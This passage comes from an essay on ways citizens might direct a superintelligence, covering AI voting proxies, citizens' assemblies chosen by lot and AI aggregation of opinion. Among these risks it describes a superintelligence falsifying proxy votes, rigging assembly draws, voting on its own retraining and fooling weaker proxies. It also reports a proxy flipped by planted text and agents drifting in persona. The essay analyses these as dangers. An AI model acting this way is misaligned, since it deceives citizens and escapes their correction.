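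Of the four, notice does the most against this plot because it works before the votes count, but it still relies on millions of inattentive people starting to pay attention within two weeks. A simpler rule would bar delegated votes from any question about delegation itself. The three delegates would then have only their own three votes, and would need the support of millions of citizens voting directly. The ban would also have to cover questions about who may vote, who sets the agenda and who runs the count. Otherwise the delegates could use their 40 million votes to change one of those rules first, then return to the delegation rules once they controlled the electorate.

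## AI proxies that vote for each citizen

The three delegates in that example were dangerous because 40 million people had chosen the same few representatives. If every citizen had a separate representative, nobody could collect that many votes, but no country has enough people to fill the role. An AI proxy, an AI agent that votes or argues for one particular citizen, might fill it instead. Proxies could also vote on all of the 31,000 or so important questions that might come up in a year, while a person has time for only 312.

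### From an interview to a vote

Habermolt, a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users, already carries out the steps that a voting proxy would need. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, describe how it works:

1. The agent interviews its user about their views.
2. It writes whatever it judges worth keeping into a text file, which serves as its memory of that person.
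3. On a schedule the user sets, it looks through the open debates, joins those where it judges that it knows enough, and writes the opinion it expects its user to hold.
4. It ranks statements that the agents have proposed as common ground, and the site combines the rankings to pick a winner.
5. A weekly email shows the user one of the agent's recent actions, usually the one that another AI model rates most likely to misrepresent them.
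6. The user can edit the memory, the opinion or the ranking, and the site recounts immediately.

Developers could retrain a model on a person's past choices instead of giving it a text file. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), Fulay, Demir and colleagues, including Landemore, expect that retraining could make predictions more accurate on familiar subjects but less reliable on new ones. They suggest trying proxies on company votes first.

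The interview already gives the agent some power over the result. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* gives the example of a Habermolt debate on banning social media for children under 15. A parent will lean towards a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

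### Where the idea came from

César Hidalgo, a physicist then at MIT, proposed in a 2018 talk that software agents could replace politicians, an idea he called augmented democracy. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, explains that the idea is attractive because parties offer bundles of policies, so voters have to take the bad ones with the good. A citizen with a software agent could choose each policy separately without studying them all.

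*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an agent that votes on every bill. Lavi admits that the plan is close to a paradox, because only people in power could set it up and it would take their power away. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book, describes proxies that could choose from detailed menus of options instead of answering yes-or-no questions, and other proxies that could speak for children, animals and future generations.

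In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal agents for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members face thousands of decisions. Each agent would learn from what its owner had written and said, and would ask the owner when unsure. According to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Buterin Says DAOs Struggle With Human Attention Scarcity*, he rejected "AI as government" and wanted the person to keep the final say.

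Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist who studied delegation in DAOs, followed in March with a broader plan, *Building Political Superintelligence* (Hall, 2026). He uses the term to mean AI tools that help citizens and governments understand politics and act on what they know, not a machine that rules. These tools include a "tireless, automated delegate" for each person.

### How often proxies get it right

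In 2024 Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo published an early test, which Gudiño-Rosero reprints. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 people chose between pairs of policies drawn from a list of 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained six language models on data from half of them and used the models to predict the choices of the other half. The best model was correct about 77% of the time. In most comparisons, the models beat the simple rule that people on the left always prefer Lula's policies and people on the right always prefer Bolsonaro's.

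Those models are now several generations old, so the 77% is mainly of historical interest. The models also had only facts such as age, education and political leaning about the people in the second half. A proxy built this way would cast the vote of a typical person with the citizen's background.

Long interviews capture more of the individual. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) built agents from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans. The agents matched participants' survey answers 85% as well as participants matched their own answers two weeks later. This is a useful way to score a proxy, since nobody can expect it to reproduce people's answers better than they do themselves.

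Hall's students had less success. *Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) reports that thirty undergraduates voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing the purpose of the exercise. Later, each student spent part of a class teaching an agent their views, and the agents voted on the same ten proposals. On average, the agents matched their students on 62% of the votes, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

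Two agents matched their students' votes on all ten. One student had asked for the questions that the agent expected her to find hardest, and the other had told the agent to argue with his answers. Hall and colleagues note that two perfect scores would be extremely unlikely if the agents were flipping coins. But the agents did better than that, and if all thirty had a 62% chance of being right on each vote, at least two would get a perfect score in about one class in forty. The two students may well have found better methods, but they would need to be tested on another class to be sure.

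Clear rules seem to make prediction easier. Hall's *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* describes an agent he told to follow the principles of ISS, a firm that advises shareholders how to vote. With the right wording of his instructions, the agent agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 proposals. But few citizens have a written voting policy, and Hall and colleagues found that on many issues the students did not know what they thought.

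The agents did worse when they had to bargain. The class gave each agent 100 tokens to buy other agents' votes in a simulated legislature. The students could watch but not interfere. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared least about and spent the proceeds on the other proposals, and the student thought he would have wanted this. Another voted against every one of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. Many agents paid for votes that were already going their way. The tokens were worth nothing outside the game, so the agents had little reason to spend them carefully. In an earlier experiment by Hall, agents that had to divide a budget spent most of their debates on procedure, and their constitution grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000.

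### How errors change a result

A proxy that is right 62% of the time sounds useless, but millions of them could still pick the right winner if they misread yes voters and no voters equally often. Suppose a share $p$ of citizens supports a proposal and each proxy is right with probability $a$. The share of yes votes will be about

$$q = ap + (1-a)(1-p)$$

With 60% support and 62% accuracy, $q$ is about 52%. The proposal still passes, but its 20-point lead shrinks to about 5 points. In an electorate of 1,000, the wrong side would win by chance about 6% of the time, and in an electorate of millions almost never. However, any rule that requires more than a simple majority would stop working. Even unanimous support would show up as 62%, so no proposal could reach a two-thirds threshold.

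Lopsided errors are more dangerous. Suppose 55% of citizens support the dam, and their proxies misread 20% of the yes voters but only 5% of the no voters. The yes votes then come to

$$0.55 \times 0.80 + 0.45 \times 0.05 = 0.4625$$

The dam loses with about 46% of the vote. These proxies are right 87% of the time but reverse the result, while even-handed proxies with only 62% accuracy would have got it right. With these error rates, a proposal would need more than 60% support to pass, even though nobody had voted for that threshold.

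In practice, errors are more common for some groups of voters than for others. In the Brazilian test, all six models predicted the choices of left-wing participants better than those of conservatives and centrists, and did better for graduates than for non-graduates. High average accuracy is therefore not enough to show that proxies are safe to use. Testers would need to publish separate error rates for yes and no voters on each kind of question.

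Officials who knew both error rates could correct the total. They could measure those rates by asking a random sample of citizens to vote for themselves, but the sample would already give a good estimate of the result. With 2,000 people, the estimate would usually be within about two percentage points of the true figure. Doing this for all 31,000 questions would take 62 million votes a year, less than one per citizen in a country of 100 million. This is a serious argument against proxies, since polling real people would take each citizen a few minutes a year and involve no guessing. Proxies might still make a small poll more accurate. Gudiño-Rosero reports that a random sample combined with a model's predictions estimated the whole group's preferences better than the sample alone, though the group had only 267 people.

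### Why proxies make the same mistakes

Proxies that run on one model share a large source of error. When a citizen's file doesn't settle a question, the model fills the gap from its training, and it tends to do so in the same way for everyone.

Habermolt shows signs of this. Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions within each debate were, with 1 meaning identical. Opinions that agents wrote unattended scored 0.745, and those written after the agent interviewed its user on the topic scored 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 unattended opinions began with the same four words. Longer files did not make the opinions more distinctive. Opinions from agents that users ran on their own software, presumably with a wider range of models, were just as alike, at 0.747, so switching suppliers may not help much. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. Similar opinions are not necessarily wrong,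 but it would be surprising if the users agreed as closely as their agents did.

Even if a model correctly estimates each citizen's chance of voting yes, it can get the result wrong when it has to cast a whole vote for each of them. Suppose the model can tell from citizens' files that 30 million would vote for a proposal and 40 million against. The files of another 30 million are inconclusive, and the model correctly gives each of these citizens a 60% chance of voting yes. If they voted for themselves, about 18 million would vote yes, and the proposal would lose by about 48 million to 52 million. But yes is the best guess for each of them, so all 30 million proxies vote yes and the proposal wins by 60 million to 40 million.

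The paper on shareholder proxies allows for counting the probabilities instead, so that each uncertain citizen adds 0.6 of a yes vote. This gives the right total of 48 million, but only if the probabilities are accurate. With this method, nobody could say how any of those 30 million citizens had voted.

### Stated wishes or judged interests

Suppose a farmer has told her proxy that she opposes the dam, but the proxy calculates that the dam would make her better off. Edmund Burke faced a similar question in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". Political theorists call a representative who follows the voters' wishes a delegate, and one who uses independent judgement about their interests a trustee. (A delegate in liquid democracy may act in either way.)

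Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested both roles on 100 invented American voters. For the delegate role, a model predicted how each voter would vote. For the trustee role, it scored how well off the voter would be after a yes and after a no, from 0 to 100, in each of the next six five-year periods. One version of the trustee then added up the scores as

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^t u_t$$

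and voted for the option with the higher total. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts.

That number can decide the vote. Suppose the model scores the farmer's life with the dam at 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 over the six periods, and her life without it at a steady 60. If $\alpha$ is 1, the dam wins by 390 to 360. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, it loses by about 118 to 97. Whoever set $\alpha$ for the whole country would decide how much the future counted in every citizen's vote.

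The trustees came closer to expert opinion on questions where experts largely agree. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On contested questions, such as immigration and the minimum wage, they moved towards the answers the model gave when it had no voter to represent. The table gives the share of votes on these questions that matched those answers.

| Invented voters | Proxy as delegate | Proxy as trustee, weighted to the long term |
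|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The trustees changed the votes of Republicans and poorer people far more than anyone else's. The gap between the two roles was also wider in the larger models, which is discouraging for anyone hoping a superintelligence would be a neutral trustee. The experiment shows how easily a model can treat its own opinions as a voter's interests, but it can't show whether either role served anyone's real wishes or interests, because another model invented the voters.

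The delegate role seems better suited to popular command. A trustee superintelligence would do what it thought best for people and would hardly need their votes. Burke's constituents could at least vote him out, and he withdrew from the 1780 Bristol election because he was going to lose. A delegate proxy can't follow wishes that its owner has never formed, but on those questions it could abstain or ask.

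### Whether a predicted vote carries consent

Even a proxy that was never wrong about a citizen's preferences might not be able to consent on the citizen's behalf. A bank that could predict with certainty that a customer would accept a loan would still need the customer's signature. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges the concern that knowing what someone would prefer falls well short of having a mandate to act for them.

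A defender can answer that citizens consent when they switch the proxy on, as they do when they choose a human delegate. This is reasonable for people who chose a proxy and can dismiss it, but not for people who received one automatically, who could easily be the majority. When the fund manager Vanguard offered small investors a choice of voting policies, only 2% of those eligible took part. If a country gave everyone a proxy unless they opted out, turnout would approach 100%, but most of the votes could come from people who had never agreed to have a proxy. Many Swiss citizens choose which questions to vote on, and automatic proxies would cast votes based on guesses for everyone who had decided not to vote.

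Consent given in advance also depends on people checking what the proxy does. On Habermolt, only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site ever revised an opinion. Habermolt's votes have no real consequences, and people might check more carefully if they did. But reviewing 31,000 votes a year at ten minutes each would take 14 hours a day. Correcting an agent on Habermolt changes only what it does in future debates, and users have to find and fix its earlier opinions one at a time. Under popular command, the superintelligence might already have carried out the orders that the proxies' earlier votes approved.

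Buterin's rule that an agent should ask when unsure would help, but citizens have time to answer about 1% of the questions. The proxy would have to abstain on any other question it was unsure about.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, object to the whole approach. They argue that people become better informed and more tolerant by discussing politics themselves, and that AI should help them do this without making judgements for them. AI Frontiers also warns that citizens who leave politics to their proxies could lose the ability to govern themselves. An assistant that explained each question but left the vote to the citizen would avoid most of these problems. It would not let citizens vote on many more than the 312 questions, but it could help them find the few that mattered most to them.

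### When the superintelligence supplies the proxies

The superintelligence itself would presumably provide the most capable proxies. It would then write the citizens' files, predict their votes, cast them and carry out the result. On any question the citizens didn't check, it would be acting on its own predictions of their votes.

The system could reverse a close result by falsifying a small share of the votes. Suppose a proposal would lose by 48 million votes to 52 million, and 3 million of the no voters were almost evenly torn. If the system recorded those 3 million as yes votes, the proposal would win by 51 million to 49 million. An audit of individual votes could not prove the falsification, since each of those people might well have voted yes. Only a comparison with a random sample of citizens voting for themselves could expose it, and the evidence would be more convincing across many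 proposals than for one.

The same thing could happen without any intent to cheat. Hall reports that agents given repetitive, grinding work more often took on the persona of an aggrieved Marxist, which he calls an example of preference drift. If one system ran all the proxies, they could drift together. He also asks what an agent would do if its owner told it to file a complaint against the company that built its model. Under popular command, the equivalent would be a vote on whether to retrain or replace the superintelligence in which the superintelligence cast most of the ballots.

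The superintelligence would control any proxies it supplied. Citizens could get theirs from other suppliers, but the market might not stay diverse. Hall imagines three systems casting 80% of shareholders' votes, so a campaign would only have to study three models instead of persuading millions of people. His own proxy reversed its vote after he planted text in a proposal. Independent proxies would also be weaker than the superintelligence and would probably rely on it for the facts about the dam, so it could fool them. Hall and colleagues cite research on negotiation in which smaller models left the people they represented worse off, often without those people noticing.

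Proxies would do least harm on small, reversible questions, where a poll of real citizens could reveal their mistakes before much depended on the proxies. They should not vote on the superintelligence itself, on who supplies the proxies, or on what proxies may vote on, just as people holding delegated votes should not vote on delegation. These questions would be few enough for citizens to answer themselves.

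## Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot

A random sample of citizens would be enough to check the work of AI proxies. In a citizens' assembly, the sample makes the decision itself, after its members have had time to study the question. Political theorists call selection by lottery sortition, and the Athenians used it to fill their Council. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, says more than 1,000 have been held worldwide.

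### From invitation to vote

Organisers first invite far more people than they need. They sent 20,000 letters for Germany's 2023 national assembly on nutrition, according to *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025). Typically only 2% to 5% of the people invited to an assembly accept, and graduates accept more often than others. A second lottery then picks the members from these volunteers, with quotas for sex, age, education and any other trait relevant to the topic. For example, a panel of 40 might have to include 19 to 21 women.

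The members usually meet over several weekends. They hear experts and campaigners from different sides, question them and discuss the evidence in small groups, where a facilitator keeps confident speakers from dominating. Then they draft recommendations and vote on them.

### How fair the lottery can be

Quotas usually make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance. Suppose half the population has a degree, and 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of ten. The panel needs five of each, so a graduate has a 6.25% chance of serving and a non-graduate 25%. With six or seven overlapping quotas, nobody could work out the fairest odds by hand.

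Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, showed that a widely used program handled this badly. It added members one at a time and checked only that the quotas still looked reachable. In nine of the ten real assemblies they examined, it left some volunteers with almost no chance. Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, works out the odds before it draws anyone. If $d(P)$ is the probability of drawing panel $P$, then volunteer $i$ serves with probability

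$$\pi_i = \sum_{P \ni i} d(P)$$

which adds up the odds of every panel that includes that volunteer. LEXIMIN makes the smallest of these probabilities as large as the quotas allow, then the second smallest, and so on. There are far too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few, finds the fairest odds over those, and searches for another panel that would make the odds fairer. When no such panel exists, it has provably found the best odds by this measure. The assembly with the most volunteers had 1,727 of them for 110 places, so equal odds would have been 6.4%. The older program gave at least one volunteer a chance of no more than 0.03%, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%.

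This guarantee covers only volunteers, so someone who works weekends and throws the invitation away has no chance of serving. Equality by Lot's *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021) objects that the volunteers are usually very unrepresentative and that quotas only supposedly make up for it.

Volunteers can also lie to improve their chance of selection. In the example, a graduate who claimed to have no degree would raise theirs from about 6% to 24%. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that LEXIMIN is vulnerable to this because it raises the lowest probabilities without limiting the highest. An alternative that limits only the highest often leaves many volunteers with no chance. A panel may also stop meeting its quotas as members drop out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) shows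 that some groups dropped out more than others across 25 American and Canadian assemblies.

### How often a random sample gets it wrong

Even a perfectly random assembly can disagree with the public by bad luck. Suppose 55% of the public favours the dam, and the assembly has $n$ members (an odd number) who vote as they would have voted at home. The chance that most of them vote against it is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{(n-1)/2} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.55^k\, 0.45^{\,n-k}$$

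| Members | Chance of rejecting a measure that 55% of the public favours | Chance of rejecting one that 52% favours |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 24% | 39% |
| 151 | 11% | 31% |
| 501 | 1.2% | 19% |
| 1,001 | Less than 0.1% | 10% |

Most assemblies have 150 members or fewer. If a body of 151 decided a hundred questions, each with 55% public support, it would go against the majority of the public on about eleven of them. Quotas reduce this error a little when they cover a trait that predicts how people vote. Errors on very close questions do less harm. If the public is split 52% to 48%, for example, the wrong result disappoints 52% of people instead of 48%.

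Bias in who accepts the invitation is more serious. Suppose 55% of the public still favours the dam, but 4% of its opponents accept and only 3% of its supporters do, perhaps because the opponents are angrier. Supporters then make up about 48% of the volunteers. An assembly of 151 drawn from them would reject the dam 70% of the time, and enlarging it to 1,001 would raise that to 92%. Quotas for age and sex would not help if angry people were keener to attend whatever their age or sex.

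Organisers can use a quota for political views to make an assembly more balanced. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026), which describes a panel in the Manchester area, notes that few assemblies have used one and that this has led to political imbalance. The Manchester organisers used quotas for both political views and concern about climate change. But organisers can only set such a quota if they know how opinion divides in the whole population, and they have to trust what volunteers tell them about their views.

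### What deliberation does to opinions

The table doesn't account for members changing their minds, which is part of what assemblies are for. The best measurements of such changes come from deliberative polls, which James Fishkin of Stanford University devised in 1988. Researchers survey a random sample, bring those people together for a weekend of balanced briefings and discussion, and survey them again.

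The changes can be large. Electricity companies in Texas held eight such polls between 1996 and 1998, and the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 American voters to a hotel in Texas for a weekend. Beforehand, 79% of the Republicans among them wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to enter legally, and afterwards 40% did. Members of a control group who stayed at home changed their views little, so events in the news probably don't explain the shift.

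It is less clear which part of the weekend changes people's minds. In a study published in 2003, Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found that members of a citizens' jury on a road through an Australian rainforest changed their views mostly while taking in information, before the formal discussion. A single jury of twelve is weak evidence, but if the finding holds more widely, the people who prepare the briefings have more influence than those who run the discussion.

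### What governments did with the advice

Ireland has put more assembly proposals to a national vote than most countries. A convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians backed same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in May 2015. On the same day, 73% of voters rejected a lower minimum age for the president, which the convention had also proposed. An assembly of 99 citizens then took up abortion, which even fairly progressive politicians had long avoided, according to Scientific American's *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*. In the assembly, 64% voted to allow abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. In May 2018, 66% of voters voted to repeal the constitutional ban.

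Many other Irish proposals never reached the voters. The government accepted the convention's advice to lower the voting age and promised a referendum for 2015, but had still not held one three years later (Farrell 2018, *What happens after a citizens' assembly*). Farrell, who led research on both bodies, concedes that the government did some "cherry-picking" but thinks the follow-through was still significant.

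Then in March 2024 voters rejected two amendments that followed an assembly on gender equality. According to Bürgerrat's *"No" in referendums on gender equality*, 67.7% voted against extending the definition of the family beyond marriage and 73.9% voted against the amendment on care work, on a turnout of 44.4%. In DemocracyNext's *What just happened in Ireland*, Farrell blames the government for largely ignoring the assembly's recommendations. The Irish Times (2024) adds that a government had also set aside the 2013 convention's proposal that the state give carers "a reasonable level of support". Disregard for such recommendations explains the care result better than the family result, since the assembly had itself wanted to protect families outside marriage. The coalition that took office in 2025 has promised no constitutional changes, The Journal (2025) reports.

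France's climate convention shows how hard it can be even to count what a government has enacted. In 2019 Emmanuel Macron promised to submit its most fully developed proposals "sans filtre" (without a filter) to a referendum or to parliament, or to enact them directly as regulations, according to Terra Nova's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020). The 150 members made 149 proposals for cutting emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. Macron immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends.

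Ministers changed many of the rest. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, and the law set the limit at two and a half. It also asked for a carbon score on every product, which the climate bill made part of a broader environmental label, according to Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat's *Tableau du Groupe d'appui* (2021). The *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, by the campaign network Réseau Action Climat, lists twelve measures that the government counted as partly or fully carried out but that were missing from the 2021 budget. One was support for compostable packaging, for which the government cited €80 million to help local councils deal with food and garden waste. In 2021 the news site Reporterre counted about 10% of the proposals as adopted unchanged, while the government claimed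 progress on most of them; both could be right, depending on whether weakened measures count. The members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

East Belgium, a German-speaking region of about 80,000 people, has made sortition permanent. Since 2019 a council of 24 citizens, chosen by lot for 18 months, has picked the subjects for separate citizens' assemblies and followed up on what they recommend. The regional parliament must debate the recommendations and explain why it rejects any of them, but it still makes the decisions.

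Few citizens' assemblies have had the final say on a policy. In 2004, one in British Columbia designed a new voting system, after the province had promised to hold a referendum on whatever it proposed. The proposal won 57.7% of the vote but needed 60%. In the Polish city of Gdańsk, the mayor promised to carry out any recommendation that at least 80% of an assembly's members supported. This comes closer to binding power, but only over matters such as flood protection and air pollution. There is therefore almost no evidence of how members behave when their vote is final, and even less of how hard outsiders would try to influence them.

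### Proposals for AI

In September 2026, Landemore and Tang made the most ambitious recent proposal, a global assembly on the pace of frontier AI. They compare the AI race to Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They would all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay leaves for the hare.

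A made-up example shows why trust matters so much here. Suppose each of six developers values a shared slowdown at 3, racing ahead at 2, and holding back while someone else races at 0. Holding back is then the better choice only if the chance that all five rivals also hold back is above two-thirds. If each rival is 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all five do is 59%, so the developer races. If each is 95% likely to, the chance rises to 77%, and the developer holds back.

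Landemore and Tang see two such hunts, one among companies and one between the United States and China. The fear of losing to China is the companies' best argument against regulation at home. Landemore and Tang think inspectors inside the labs can supply some of the missing trust and the assembly can supply the rest. The assembly's members would have no stake in any lab, but they would still depend on the inspectors to find hidden data centres. An assembly of 151 that mirrored the world's population would have about 26 Chinese members and only 6 Americans. Neither government has an obvious reason to trust it over its own intelligence agencies.

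Public opinion, at least in the United States, seems to favour an AI slowdown, but the Trump administration rejects one. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that across five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

A month before the September proposal, Landemore published a broader plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what they want from AI, which could produce a draft charter within months. Citizens would then revise it in online discussions. If there were time, national assemblies and referendums would follow, and a global assembly could ratify or replace the result. She points out that Meta has already run online deliberations with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries.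 No court could enforce her charter, which she compares to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Landemore had earlier suggested that a worldwide assembly might replace or join OpenAI's board, which would come closer to direct popular command.

Other efforts are more modest. The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to include community assemblies in international talks on AI. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

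All of these would govern how companies develop AI or how officials use it, which is much less than commanding a finished superintelligence. An assembly on the pace of AI would return to one main question a few times a year. An assembly in command would have to write the system's standing instructions, judge how it had interpreted them and correct it. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an essay from August 2026, argues that assemblies are suited to deciding questions of values and acceptable risk, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, but are too slow and lack the expertise to diagnose a technical failure. They could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. With a superintelligence, those limits would be standing instructions, and the reviews would need evidence not prepared by the system.

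### Whether outsiders should defer to the assembly

Suppose 55% of the public opposes the dam, but 60% of an assembly supports it after hearing evidence for four weekends. Defenders of sortition would say that the members have reached the view the public would hold if everyone had the time. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that people outside the room have no way of knowing this. They did not hear the evidence, and the members, having changed their minds, no longer resemble them. If the decision binds everyone, outsiders must obey people they did not choose and cannot dismiss. Lafont calls this blind deference and thinks it is incompatible with self-government, however good the decision is.

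Alexander Guerrero, a philosopher at Rutgers University, thinks elections already require as much deference from citizens as assemblies chosen by lot would, with little benefit. He argues that voters know too little to hold politicians to account, so organised interests capture the politicians. In a 2014 article and his book *Lottocracy* (2024), he proposes replacing parliament with separate legislatures for subjects such as farming or health, each with about 300 members chosen by lot for three years. Landemore's *Open Democracy* (2020) also gives assemblies real power, but would let other citizens propose laws and force referendums on the assemblies' decisions.

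The equal chance of serving does little to answer Lafont in a large country. If Guerrero's scheme had twenty legislatures, each replacing a hundred members a year, 100,000 people would serve over fifty years, or one in a thousand in a country with 100 million adults. In a discussion published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang accepts that most people never receive an invitation and need other ways to take part. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes research on AI and democracy for concentrating on temporary assemblies and neglecting the lasting groups through which most people take part in politics.

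Ireland's voters rejected the amendments in 2024, so they were not deferring blindly. Lafont's objection is therefore strong against an assembly whose decisions are final but much weaker against one that drafts an instruction for everyone to vote on. However, citizens have time for only about 312 votes a year, and an assembly would be most useful on the thousands of other questions. Landemore's referendums would help with those if the superintelligence waited long enough for people to call one.

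### A smaller target

An assembly is easier to attack than an electorate. If 151 members favour the dam by 83 to 68, an attacker can defeat it by changing eight votes. In an electorate of 100 million with the same 55% support, the attacker would have to change five million. Eight bribes of $1 million cost $8 million, while five million bribes of $100 cost $500 million and would be impossible to hide.

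Short terms and rotation make up for some of this. An attacker has only weeks to find members who are willing to sell their votes, and has to start again with the next assembly. Procaccia argues in *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* that members can vote their conscience because they cannot seek another term and owe nothing to parties or outside interests. However, a member with no political career to protect has less to lose by taking a bribe. Keeping names secret until after the vote makes members harder to find, but the public then has to take the organisers' word that the members exist and that the draw was honest. A secret vote makes bribery riskier for the briber, who can't check how members voted.

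*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes several lottery-chosen juries working in parallel to oversee advanced AI. If three separate assemblies of 151 people considered the dam and two had to agree, the chance of a wrong result through bad luck would fall from 11% to about 3%, and an attacker would have to corrupt two bodies instead of one. But any bias in who volunteers would affect all three.

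An attacker might do better to rig the lottery, which is possible without changing anyone's chance of being drawn. Suppose a fair draw would produce an average of 72 supporters of a measure among 151 members, and the measure would pass less than a third of the time. With a large enough pool, whoever controlled the software could arrange for 90% of draws to produce 76 supporters and 10% to produce only 36. The average would still be 72 and every volunteer's chance would be unchanged, but the measure would pass nine times in ten. A superintelligence that could predict each volunteer's vote would be well placed to do this.

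LEXIMIN fixes each person's chance of serving but leaves some freedom over who serves with whom. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) offers algorithms that would remove this freedom by spreading the probability as evenly as possible over all the panels that meet the quotas. Independent auditors would still have to confirm that the organisers ran the right program on the real list of volunteers.

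### Who briefs the members

The most direct way to influence an assembly is to write its briefings. Human organisers usually deal with this by inviting experts who disagree. The fourth Brussels climate assembly, which planned to gather about 65 residents in autumn 2026 to discuss digital technology, has a panel of specialists who monitor the quality of the content and the process (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*).

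AI already does part of this work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes a Seoul professor's assembly on climate policy, in which AI sorted other citizens' comments, found answers in the news and summarised the results for the 50 residents taking part. In Taiwan, 447 people chosen by lot met in 44 online rooms to discuss fake celebrity advertisements, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day, according to Tang's website, *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*. It says that 85% of them agreed on the resulting measures, which became law with support from several parties. The members could check the summary against what they had said, but they could not check a superintelligence's forecast of a river in the same way.

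If an assembly were deciding whether a superintelligence should build a dam, the best expert on the dam would be the superintelligence itself. Lafont objects that citizens outside an assembly must defer to its members. Her objection would be considerably stronger here, because the members would in turn defer to the system. Inviting rival experts would help only if some of them could find the mistakes in the system's forecasts. Members could at least ask for its record on earlier projects, with independent engineers measuring the results.

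Organisers could also run two assemblies on the same question and let only one hear from the system. With 151 members in each, support would have to differ by about 11 percentage points for organisers to be reasonably sure that the system's briefing had caused the difference. With 1,001 in each, a gap of between four and five points would be enough. Even then, the system might have changed members' minds by telling them something true that the human experts had missed.

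## Having AI combine public views into one instruction

A citizens' assembly asks a few people to study a question for weeks, while an aggregator can ask everyone because software reads the responses. The risk is also greater than with AI proxies, because an aggregator that misreads the public gets the whole instruction wrong rather than one person's vote.

### Opinion maps and group statements

On Polis, an online platform that Taiwan's government used in 2015 while drawing up rules for Uber, participants write short statements themselves and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's, but cannot reply to them. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. It scores each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, with a small correction for groups that cast few votes.

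Suppose 90 people form one group and 10 form another. A statement that all 90 and one of the 10 support has 91% support overall, but it scores only 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1. A statement that 70% of each group supports ranks higher, with a score of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. This scoring stops a large group from simply outvoting a small one, but it also gives ten people something close to a veto. The result also depends on how the software divides people into groups.

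The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that 57 people at its Seoul workshop in July 2026 used Polis to vote on 33 statements. They agreed most widely that most current AI cooperation tools will fail under real political incentives. Polis can find such points of agreement, but *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out that it works from votes and largely ignores people's reasons. Somebody must also turn its list of popular statements into an instruction.

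The Habermas Machine, a system of language models from Google DeepMind, writes the text itself. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five. A round took about fifteen minutes:

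1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick the best few.
4. The participants ranked those themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
5. The system wrote revised statements, and the participants ranked them again.

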